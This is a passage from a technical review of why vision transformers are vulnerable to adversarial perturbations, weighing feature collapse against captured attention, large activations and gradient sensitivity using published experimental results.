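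ViTs also rely heavily on phase for ordinary recognition. When Kim and colleagues combined the phases of one photograph with the magnitudes of another, ViT-B assigned 33.9% of the resulting images to the class of the phase photograph and 0.3% to the class of the magnitude photograph. For ResNet-50, the figures were 2.0% and 0.1%. A phase attack in any frequency band therefore changes information that ViT-B depends on.

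### Filtering finished perturbations

More recent work filters the perturbations of ordinary attacks instead of designing special ones. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked datasets of small photographs with PGD and three other methods. They passed both the clean and the attacked images through the same low-pass filter, raising its cut-off in steps and measuring accuracy at each one. The clean images serve as a baseline, because a strong filter causes errors on them too.

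Convolutional networks were almost equally accurate on clean and attacked images when the filter let through only the lowest frequencies. As it let through higher frequencies, their accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images first rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the middle and high frequencies caused the drop. For ViT-B, DeiT-B and Swin-B, accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, and the gap widened quickly as middle frequencies were added. Chen and colleagues conclude that low- and middle-frequency perturbations are the most effective against transformers.

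This is the best evidence for a characteristic band, and it comes from attacks that did not use frequency. The band's exact position is uncertain. Chen and colleagues note that the cut-off at which accuracy peaks varies with image size, and their images were much smaller than ImageNet photographs. But *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ImageNet. It compares the spectra of PGD perturbations made against an ordinary ViT-B, an adversarially trained ViT-B and a classifier built on an image-generating model. Of the three, the ordinary ViT-B relied most on middle frequencies.

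The unrestricted attacks in the other experiments show which frequencies an attacker uses when all are available, but an attacker limited to one band can apparently still succeed. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports PGD attacks on vision-language models, which take in both images and text. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded on 79% of 400 samples, and attacks restricted to high frequencies succeeded on 82%.

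The low-frequency result also fits poorly with the idea that averaging lets low frequencies through. On a 224-pixel image, every wave with between 1 and 13 cycles lies wholly in the differences between tokens, which averaging over all tokens should remove. Such a perturbation could still survive if attention gives most weight to nearby patches, since a slow wave changes neighbours by similar amounts. It could also survive through the residual connection or by altering the attention weights. Any of these would explain the result, but the low-pass theorem does not imply any of them.

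### Robust networks filter more

Chen and colleagues' results for convolutional networks suggest that reliance on low frequencies is not itself the weakness, since training a network to be robust appeared to increase that reliance. In a standard ResNet-18, the damage came from the middle and high frequencies of the attacked images, while in an adversarially trained one it came from the low and middle frequencies, as in ordinary ViTs. Adversarial training can therefore give a network without attention the frequency pattern supposedly characteristic of attention.

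Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found a related change in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They compared the standard image encoder with FARE and TeCoA, two versions trained further on perturbed images, and took the Fourier transform of the weights that map pixels to tokens. FARE's weights responded more strongly to low frequencies than the standard encoder's and less strongly to many high ones. This filtering acts on image frequencies before the first attention operation.

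The first attention block had changed too. Nie and colleagues compared its output for a plain white image with its output for each of 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.37 in standard CLIP and 0.95 in FARE, so the robust model's block produces almost the same output for any image. They also found that it attends mainly to uninformative bright regions, where they think a small perturbation has little relative effect. In terms of the equations above, a perturbation can do little by altering this block's attention weights. The similarity is between images, not between the tokens of one image, so this isn't feature collapse. The residual connection also still carries the image's own tokens past the block.

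Nie and colleagues then moved parts of FARE into standard CLIP, starting from the input. They tested the models on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, using AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels. Standard CLIP was 0% accurate. Replacing only its map from pixels to tokens with FARE's raised accuracy to 55.0%, and replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%.

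They also imitated both changes without retraining the network. They blurred the image slightly and replaced most of the first attention block's output with a fixed table of vectors, which they had adjusted on 2,000 attacked images. The effects on Caltech256, in per cent, were as follows.

| Change to standard CLIP | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 0.0 |
| Fixed attention output | 88.3 | 44.2 |
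| Blur | 87.3 | 57.5 |
| Both | 86.9 | 82.5 |

These gains may be smaller than they look. They measure robustness only if the attacker recomputed the perturbations for each altered network, since perturbations computed on standard CLIP might fail because they don't transfer. Averaged over 16 collections of images, TeCoA's accuracy fell only from 49.6% on clean images to 48.2% under AutoAttack, a suspiciously small drop for an attack aimed at the model itself. The JPEG results of Aldahdooh and colleagues show how much can change when an attacker anticipates a filter.

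The change in FARE's weights doesn't depend on those accuracy figures, though. Adversarial training made the network filter out more high image frequencies, which is difficult to explain if ViTs are vulnerable because they depend on low frequencies.

Low-frequency features don't guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues attacked MobileNet, a small convolutional network, using only waves of up to 15 cycles across the image, and its accuracy fell to 17.5%. They then trained the same kind of network on images that contained only those waves. It classified 58.6% of clean filtered images correctly, but 0.3% when they attacked that band. A network that depends entirely on one band can evidently be very fragile there. Adversarial training adds stability against perturbations within the frequencies the network still uses, but a spectrum doesn't show how.

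A perturbation's spectrum doesn't show whether it causes feature collapse, either. Suppose a photograph gives two tokens the values −10 and 10. A perturbation that adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second narrows the gap from 20 to 18, while the reverse perturbation widens it to 22. The two perturbations have the same frequencies and strength, but only the first makes the tokens more alike.

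## What ordinary adversarial examples do inside the model

If the fifth premise is true, ordinary attacks should make tokens more alike, and networks whose tokens stay distinct should be harder to fool. Researchers can test this by recording the tokens while a network processes attacked images, or by changing how much the tokens converge and then attacking the network.

### Following a perturbation through ViT-B

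*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) traces perturbations through the 12 blocks of a ViT-B trained on ImageNet. For each of 500 photographs, the researchers picked a second photograph from a random class and searched for a small perturbation that would give the first nearly the same final class token as the second. The attack is useful here because it takes no account of token similarity. It differs from PGD because it targets another image's features rather than the label.

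They then compared each attacked class token with its clean version, block by block. The two were very similar in blocks 0 to 2, then diverged gradually in blocks 3 to 8 and sharply in blocks 9 to 11, where the attacked token also came to resemble the target's. The patch tokens changed in a similar way. In the first three blocks, at least 80% of the patch vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with their clean versions. The feed-forward outputs changed first and the attention outputs later, while the sums after the residual connection stayed closer to their clean values even in the late blocks.

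Islam and colleagues also scored the importance of individual neurons as activation times gradient. For every patch, they listed the top 2% of neurons in the clean image and in the attacked one, then counted those that appeared only on the second list. There were few in blocks 0 to 2. The share reached 30 to 40% in blocks 3 to 8 and peaked at 60 to 70% in the late blocks, before dropping in the last one or two. Since only 2% of a patch's neurons can be on its list, these percentages must be shares of the list or counts pooled over many patches. A neuron can also appear only on the second list because its gradient changed, even if its activation didn't.

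The results show a small disturbance growing with depth. The feed-forward networks were affected earlier and more strongly than attention, which fits less well with the idea that attention starts the damage. Islam and colleagues also built a defence that scales down the activations of the neurons they had identified, and they report 77.8% accuracy on attacked images. This suggests that those neurons carry much of the damage, although an attacker who knew about the defence might find a way around it.

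### Tokens that move and tokens that merge

All these measurements compare a token with its own clean version. Feature collapse concerns how similar different tokens of one image are to each other, which can change independently of how far each token moves. Suppose a clean image gives the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1). If an attack swaps them, each has a cosine similarity of 0 with its clean version, but the two are no more alike than before. If the attack instead turns both into (1, 1), each moves less, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to its clean version, but the two become identical.

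Tokens can collapse even if each stays very similar to its clean version. If 196 tokens of equal length have a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, turning each towards their mean until every pair has a cosine of 0.95 still leaves each token with a cosine of about 0.85 with its clean version. The patches that Islam and colleagues found nearly unchanged in the early blocks could therefore have become much more similar to one another.

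The drop in the last blocks is equally uninformative about collapse. Islam and colleagues attribute it partly to "a convergence of representations", which sounds like feature collapse, but they counted neurons that mattered only in the attacked image. A lower count means that the network relied on more of the same neurons for the clean and attacked images, which can happen whether or not the differences between patches shrink.

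Islam and colleagues don't report how similar the tokens of an attacked image are to one another, and the main experiments in the robustness studies described below don't measure this either. A simple test would be to run PGD and record the average cosine similarity between tokens at every layer for clean images, attacked images whose predicted label changed, and images with random noise of the same size. If the similarity rose no more under attack than under noise, that would be strong evidence against the fifth premise.

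### More varied attention

Without that measurement, interventions offer indirect evidence. The attention matrix is an obvious place to intervene. If all its rows are the same, every position receives the same output from attention, so making the rows differ should help keep the tokens distinct.

Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, found that the rows of the attention matrix are often very similar in practice. In the last layer of FAN, a ViT design built for robustness, nearly all tokens attended to the same few others, and adding noise to the image changed which ones these were. Guo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is a loss that penalises similarity between attention rows. A network trained with this loss developed an almost diagonal attention matrix, in which each token attends mostly to itself. The second averages each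 token with its neighbours before attention, over an area that the network sets for each token.

The table gives their results for FAN. Corruption error is averaged over 15 kinds of natural image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

| Version of FAN | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| Neighbour averaging | 84.3 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
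| Diversification loss | 84.0 | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| Both | 84.3 | 43.7 | 42.3 |

The two remedies together also lowered the corruption error of DeiT-B, from 48.5 to 46.6, and of Swin-B, from 54.4 to 51.9.

None of these figures measures resistance to a computed attack. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, despite having "adversarial" in its full name. Guo and colleagues mention adversarial examples as a motivation, but their main experiments cover only natural corruptions and unusual images.

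Even for natural corruptions, the results don't consistently favour diversity. Both the diversification loss and averaging neighbours helped, although the first should keep tokens distinct and the second should make them more alike. Plain averaging over a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, with nothing learned, also lowered FAN's corruption error from 46.1 to 45.6, but reduced clean accuracy by 0.3 points. These effects on token similarity are inferred from the design of the remedies, because Guo and colleagues measured the similarity of attention, not of tokens.

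### Subtracting one attention map from another

Differential attention goes further, by removing part of the average that attention computes. It calculates two attention matrices from separate queries and keys and subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{output} = (A_1 - \lambda A_2)V ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a learned number that usually starts at 0.8. The aim is to cancel attention to irrelevant parts of the input.

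The subtraction also shrinks the mean component of the values. Each row of $A_1$ and $A_2$ sums to 1, so each row of the combined matrix sums to $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the mean component shrinks to a fifth. In the earlier example, attention turned the token values 0 and 10 into 3 and 6. If the second matrix averages the two tokens, subtracting 0.8 × 5 = 4 from each output leaves −1 and 2. The gap is still 3, but the mean has fallen from 4.5 to 0.5. If suppressing the shared component protected a network, differential attention should make the network harder to fool.

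Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, found the opposite in shallow networks. Their explanation concerns how strongly the attention matrices react to a change in the image. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two matrices with respect to the perturbation and $\theta$ is the angle between them, the gradient $g$ of the difference satisfies

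$$\|g\|^2 = \|g_1\|^2 + \lambda^2\|g_2\|^2 - 2\lambda\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\cos\theta .$$

Suppose the two gradients are equally long and $\lambda$ is 0.8. Subtraction then gives 0.2 times the sensitivity of $A_1$ alone if the gradients point the same way, and 1.8 times if they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favours opposite directions, because the subtraction sharpens attention only if one matrix increases where the other decreases. They often found opposing gradients in trained networks.

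Among ViTs with a single attention layer, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the differential versions had higher fooling rates than the ordinary ones throughout. On CIFAR-10, with changes of only 1 brightness level, the fooling rate rose from 41% for a starting $\lambda$ of 0.5 to 68% for 0.7 and 85% for 0.8, then fell to 50% for 0.9 and 42% for 0.95. A larger $\lambda$ removes more of the mean component, so if that component were the source of the weakness, the rate should have fallen steadily as $\lambda$ increased.

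Depth complicates the result. Takahashi and colleagues built networks with up to 12 layers, and the deeper differential networks were harder to fool than ordinary ones with perturbations of 1 brightness level. At 4 levels, attacks succeeded against both kinds at high rates, so the protection is limited to very small perturbations. Takahashi and colleagues attribute it to noise cancellation, in which each layer subtracts some of the disturbance that the two attention matrices share. Reduced collapse could also explain it, because tokens converge over many layers and a remedy for collapse should therefore help only in deep networks. The main experiments don't measure token similarity, so they can't show which explanation is right.

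The results for larger models were less clear. Takahashi and colleagues compared CLIP with DiffCLIP, a version that uses differential attention. DiffCLIP was easier to fool on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, but the difference was small on ImageNet.

### Fewer tokens in each attention operation

The result most favourable to the collapse explanation comes from a network that excludes some tokens from attention. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to each block of a DeiT that selects which tokens the block processes. The other tokens pass unchanged to the next block. A second module mixes each patch with its neighbours when computing queries, keys and values.

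Akkaya and colleagues used ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, to train versions with different targets for the share of tokens selected. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the figures for attacked and corrupted images are averages over many kinds of attack and corruption.

| Network | Clean | Attacked | Naturally corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeiT-S | 80.9 | 26.3 | 56.0 |
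| All tokens take part | 84.5 | 32.5 | 62.9 |
| Target of 50% | 81.9 | 33.3 | 57.8 |
| Target of 30% | 80.0 | 40.1 | 54.5 |
| Target of 20% | 75.4 | 45.9 | 48.2 |

A token that skips a block also skips that block's averaging, so tokens should stay more distinct in the networks that select fewer of them. Those networks were also the most accurate under attack, as we would expect from the fifth premise.

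The gain has other possible explanations. The choice of tokens is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, so a gradient-based attack may fail to change the selection, and the networks might look more robust than they are. Skipping a block also bypasses its feed-forward network, where Islam and colleagues saw perturbations grow first. Accuracy under attack was also nearly flat between 100% and 50%, even though the amount of averaging fell considerably over that range.

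The version in which all tokens take part differs from DeiT mainly in mixing neighbouring patches, which should make tokens more alike, yet its accuracy under attack was 6 points higher. Akkaya and colleagues' main results don't include token similarity, so we can't tell how much either change affected that similarity.

The experiment shows that robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption can move in opposite directions. As the share of selected tokens fell from 100% to 20%, accuracy on attacked images rose by 13 points and accuracy on corrupted images fell by 15. The corruption scores of Guo and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how well their networks would withstand an attack.

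### What changes when a network learns to resist damage

Another approach is to make a network more robust and see what has changed inside it. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this with a ViT-B in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. Despite the title, they trained it on images with Gaussian blur or noise, not on computed attacks. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It barely changed accuracy on noisy images, and training on noise barely changed accuracy on blurred ones.

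The networks now recognised damaged images in earlier blocks. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues measured this by applying the final classifier to the class token of each block and noting where the correct answer first appeared. Attention also changed, particularly after training on blur, when the difference in how widely it spread over clean and blurred images shrank.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues examined the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a token as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They compared the dictionary items active for a patch and for its damaged counterpart near the end of the ViT. The similarities had almost the same distribution before and after the additional training, so the researchers concluded that training hadn't fundamentally changed the features.

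This is weak evidence that a ViT can become more robust without learning to keep its tokens apart, because the comparison again pairs each patch with its own clean version. Each network also had its own separately trained dictionary, and two networks can have equally stable features without having the same ones. Because the damage was natural, the result is also little evidence about adversarial attacks. Nie and colleagues examined a robust version of CLIP trained on computed perturbations, and its first layers did differ substantially from those of the standard version.

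### Token groups as a source of robustness

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) take almost the opposite view of token similarity. In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, they credit attention with making ViTs more robust, and link this to its tendency to group tokens into clusters. Their explanation uses the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation keeps what is needed for the answer and discards the rest. Clusters that follow the objects in an image, like the separate groups for dog and lawn in the earlier example, would do this. Their model, FAN, extends attention from tokens to channels, the individual coordinates of the tokens, and they report that it is much more robust than comparable convolutional networks and ViTs.

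The scores Guo and colleagues report for FAN support this for natural damage. FAN's corruption error was 46.1, lower than DeiT-B's 48.5 and Swin-B's 54.4, even though FAN was the smaller network. It was only slightly better than the 46.8 of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network. These scores compare whole designs, so they don't isolate the effect of grouping.

There is also good reason to doubt that the argument extends to adversarial attacks, because averaging dampens changes that differ from patch to patch but not those that all the patches share. Grouping may even help the attacker, who can move patches in the same way if the network processes them in the same way.

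Still, if Zhou, Yu and colleagues are right, an increase in average token similarity isn't enough to predict failure under attack. As with segmentation, it matters whether tokens merge within objects or across them.

### A patch that captures attention

The best-supported rival explanation also attributes the vulnerability to attention, but says the problem is that attention concentrates too much on one place. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) let an attacker replace one or more 16-by-16 patches of an image with any pixels. To make the comparison fair, they trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are similar in size, with the same recipe. The table gives fooling rates in per cent on images that both networks had classified correctly.

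| Patches under attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 61.5 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 87.2 |

A single patch covers 0.5% of the image. The two models' ranking was reversed when Gu and colleagues damaged 160 of the 196 patches with natural corruptions such as noise and blur. DeiT-S then misclassified 22.1% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 43.4%.

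Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. Attention can give naturally damaged patches little weight, but an attacker can design a patch whose key matches the queries of many other tokens, so that those tokens all attend to it. They measured how much the prediction depended on the attacked patch and found that it accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient with respect to the pixels in DeiT-S, about four times its share of the image, and 0.42% in ResNet-50, slightly less than its share. The patch also worked much better when they moved it exactly onto another patch position than when they moved it by a single pixel, which suggests that its effect depends on forming one complete token.

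Results for other designs fit the explanation. Swin, which limits attention to local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Mixer-B, which uses patches but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to that of ResNet-50. Mixer-B responded quite differently to the attack on feature diversity, which transferred better to it than to most ViTs.

An attack that draws attention to one patch can, by doing so, make tokens more alike. If every token attends only to the attacked patch, attention produces the same output at every position. Finding that tokens become more similar under attack would therefore not prove that the similarity caused the model's error.

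The remedy that Gu and colleagues propose helps to separate the two explanations. They divide the attention scores by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}/T}} ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for token $i$. Suppose the attacked patch has a score 10 points above each of the other 195, for every token. With $T=1$, it receives 99% of the weight. With $T=2$, it receives 43%. All positions get the same output in both cases, so the outputs are equally collapsed, but the second contains far less of the attacker's patch.

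A higher softmax temperature makes attention more like a plain average, which should make tokens more similar. Gu and colleagues found that raising the temperature made DeiT harder to fool with adversarial patches, with little loss of clean accuracy. If token similarity were the main cause of DeiT's vulnerability, the change should have made it easier to fool.

Captured attention is still a limited explanation of ordinary adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues assume in their formal argument that the attacked patch receives nearly all the attention, but in their visualisations most of the attention stays on the object. The high fooling rates also depend on visible patches. When Gu and colleagues limited the change to about 8 brightness levels, one patch fooled DeiT-Ti on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. An ordinary perturbation can change every patch slightly, and the patch experiments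 don't show whether such small changes capture attention in the same way.

### Abnormally large activations

Some large transformers contain a few activations that are far larger than the rest. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) suggest in *Robustness Tokens* that attacks may exploit these activations. They mainly propose a defence that adds ten learned tokens to the input without changing the network's weights. They train these tokens to preserve the features of clean images and restore those of attacked images to their clean values.

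The added tokens raised DINOv2-L's accuracy under AutoAttack from 1.8% to 60.1%. Pulfer and colleagues computed the attacks on the network without the added tokens because they assume the defender keeps the tokens secret. An attacker with access to them might do much better. Larger networks gained more than smaller ones, which led to the idea about large activations, a feature of larger networks.

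One test compared the largest activation in each layer for one image and its attacked version in three ViT-L models. The attack made the largest activations much smaller in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, but somewhat larger in DeiT-III, mostly in the last few layers. The added tokens restored normal values in DINOv2, but in OpenCLIP they seemed to push the activations above normal.

Pulfer and colleagues first offer the idea as an intuition and later call it a discovery, but one image per model is thin evidence for that. The activations don't change in a consistent direction, and the added tokens also protect smaller networks that have no such activations. The tokens raised DINOv2-S's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 29.5%. A better test would hold the largest activations at their values from the clean image while the network processed the attacked version. If the correct answer returned, those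 activations would be part of the cause.

Such activations could also make measurements of collapse misleading, because a token with one very large activation has a large norm. As shown earlier, a few such tokens can keep the ratio of token differences to the mean component high even when nearly all the tokens are identical. An attack that only shrank these tokens would lower the ratio, which would look like collapse even though no token had changed direction. Studies of token similarity under attack should therefore report cosine similarity as well as diversity.

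### Sensitivity that needs no attention

The simplest explanation applies to convolutional networks as well as to ViTs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by roughly

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} .$$

The fast gradient sign method gives each change the same sign as the corresponding gradient entry, so all the terms are positive and their total is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Many tiny effects can then add up to a large one. Suppose the correct label leads its nearest rival by 10 points and the attacker may change each number by up to 4 brightness levels. The lead disappears if each level of change in each number reduces the lead by 0.000017 points.

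Random noise of the same strength is far less effective because most of its effects cancel. If all the gradients have the same size, changes with random signs typically have a total effect about 390 times smaller than changes whose signs match the gradients. That factor is roughly the square root of 150,528, the number of input values in a 224 × 224 colour image. A network can therefore cope well with noise and still fail under attack.

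The argument is only an approximation, since the gradient changes as the image does. But it doesn't depend on attention, tokens or collapse, and it is consistent with the near-total success of white-box attacks on both families of network. Even in the patch experiments, where ResNet-50 did much better than DeiT-S, four patches fooled ResNet-50 on 87.2% of images.

Gradient sensitivity and feature collapse are compatible explanations. The gradient determines which direction raises the loss, and moving the input in that direction might also merge tokens. Collapse would then describe how a ViT fails, but not why small perturbations can make it fail.

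### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different expectations about what an ordinary attack does and what should prevent it.

| Explanation | Effect on tokens | Networks without attention | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collapse | Tokens grow more alike | Less vulnerable, if attention causes the collapse | Keeping tokens apart |
| Captured attention | Many tokens take on the content of a few patches | Less vulnerable to attacks on single patches | Spreading attention more evenly |
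| Large activations | A few very long tokens change | Depends on whether they have such activations | Holding those activations at their clean values |
| Gradient sensitivity | Tokens move in any direction that raises the loss | About equally vulnerable | Making the output less sensitive to the input |

Token similarity alone could not distinguish feature collapse from captured attention, because captured attention can also make tokens alike. To tell them apart, one would have to restore parts of the clean computation during an attack. If captured attention causes the error, restoring the clean attention weights should correct the answer. The experiment proposed earlier, which recombines the means and token differences from clean and attacked inputs, would test for collapse in the same way.

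Targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, provide some evidence that merging tokens doesn't alone explain the vulnerability. With a single patch and a randomly chosen target class, Gu and colleagues made DeiT-S give the chosen answer on 24.9% of images, compared with 7.4% for ResNet-50. The attack that Islam and colleagues traced moved the class token towards that of a chosen photograph. Merging tokens would remove information from the network, but it wouldn't by itself favour one of a thousand labels. An attacker could merge the tokens around a point the classifier associates with the chosen label, but the position of that point would then determine the answer, and the tokens could produce the same label without merging.
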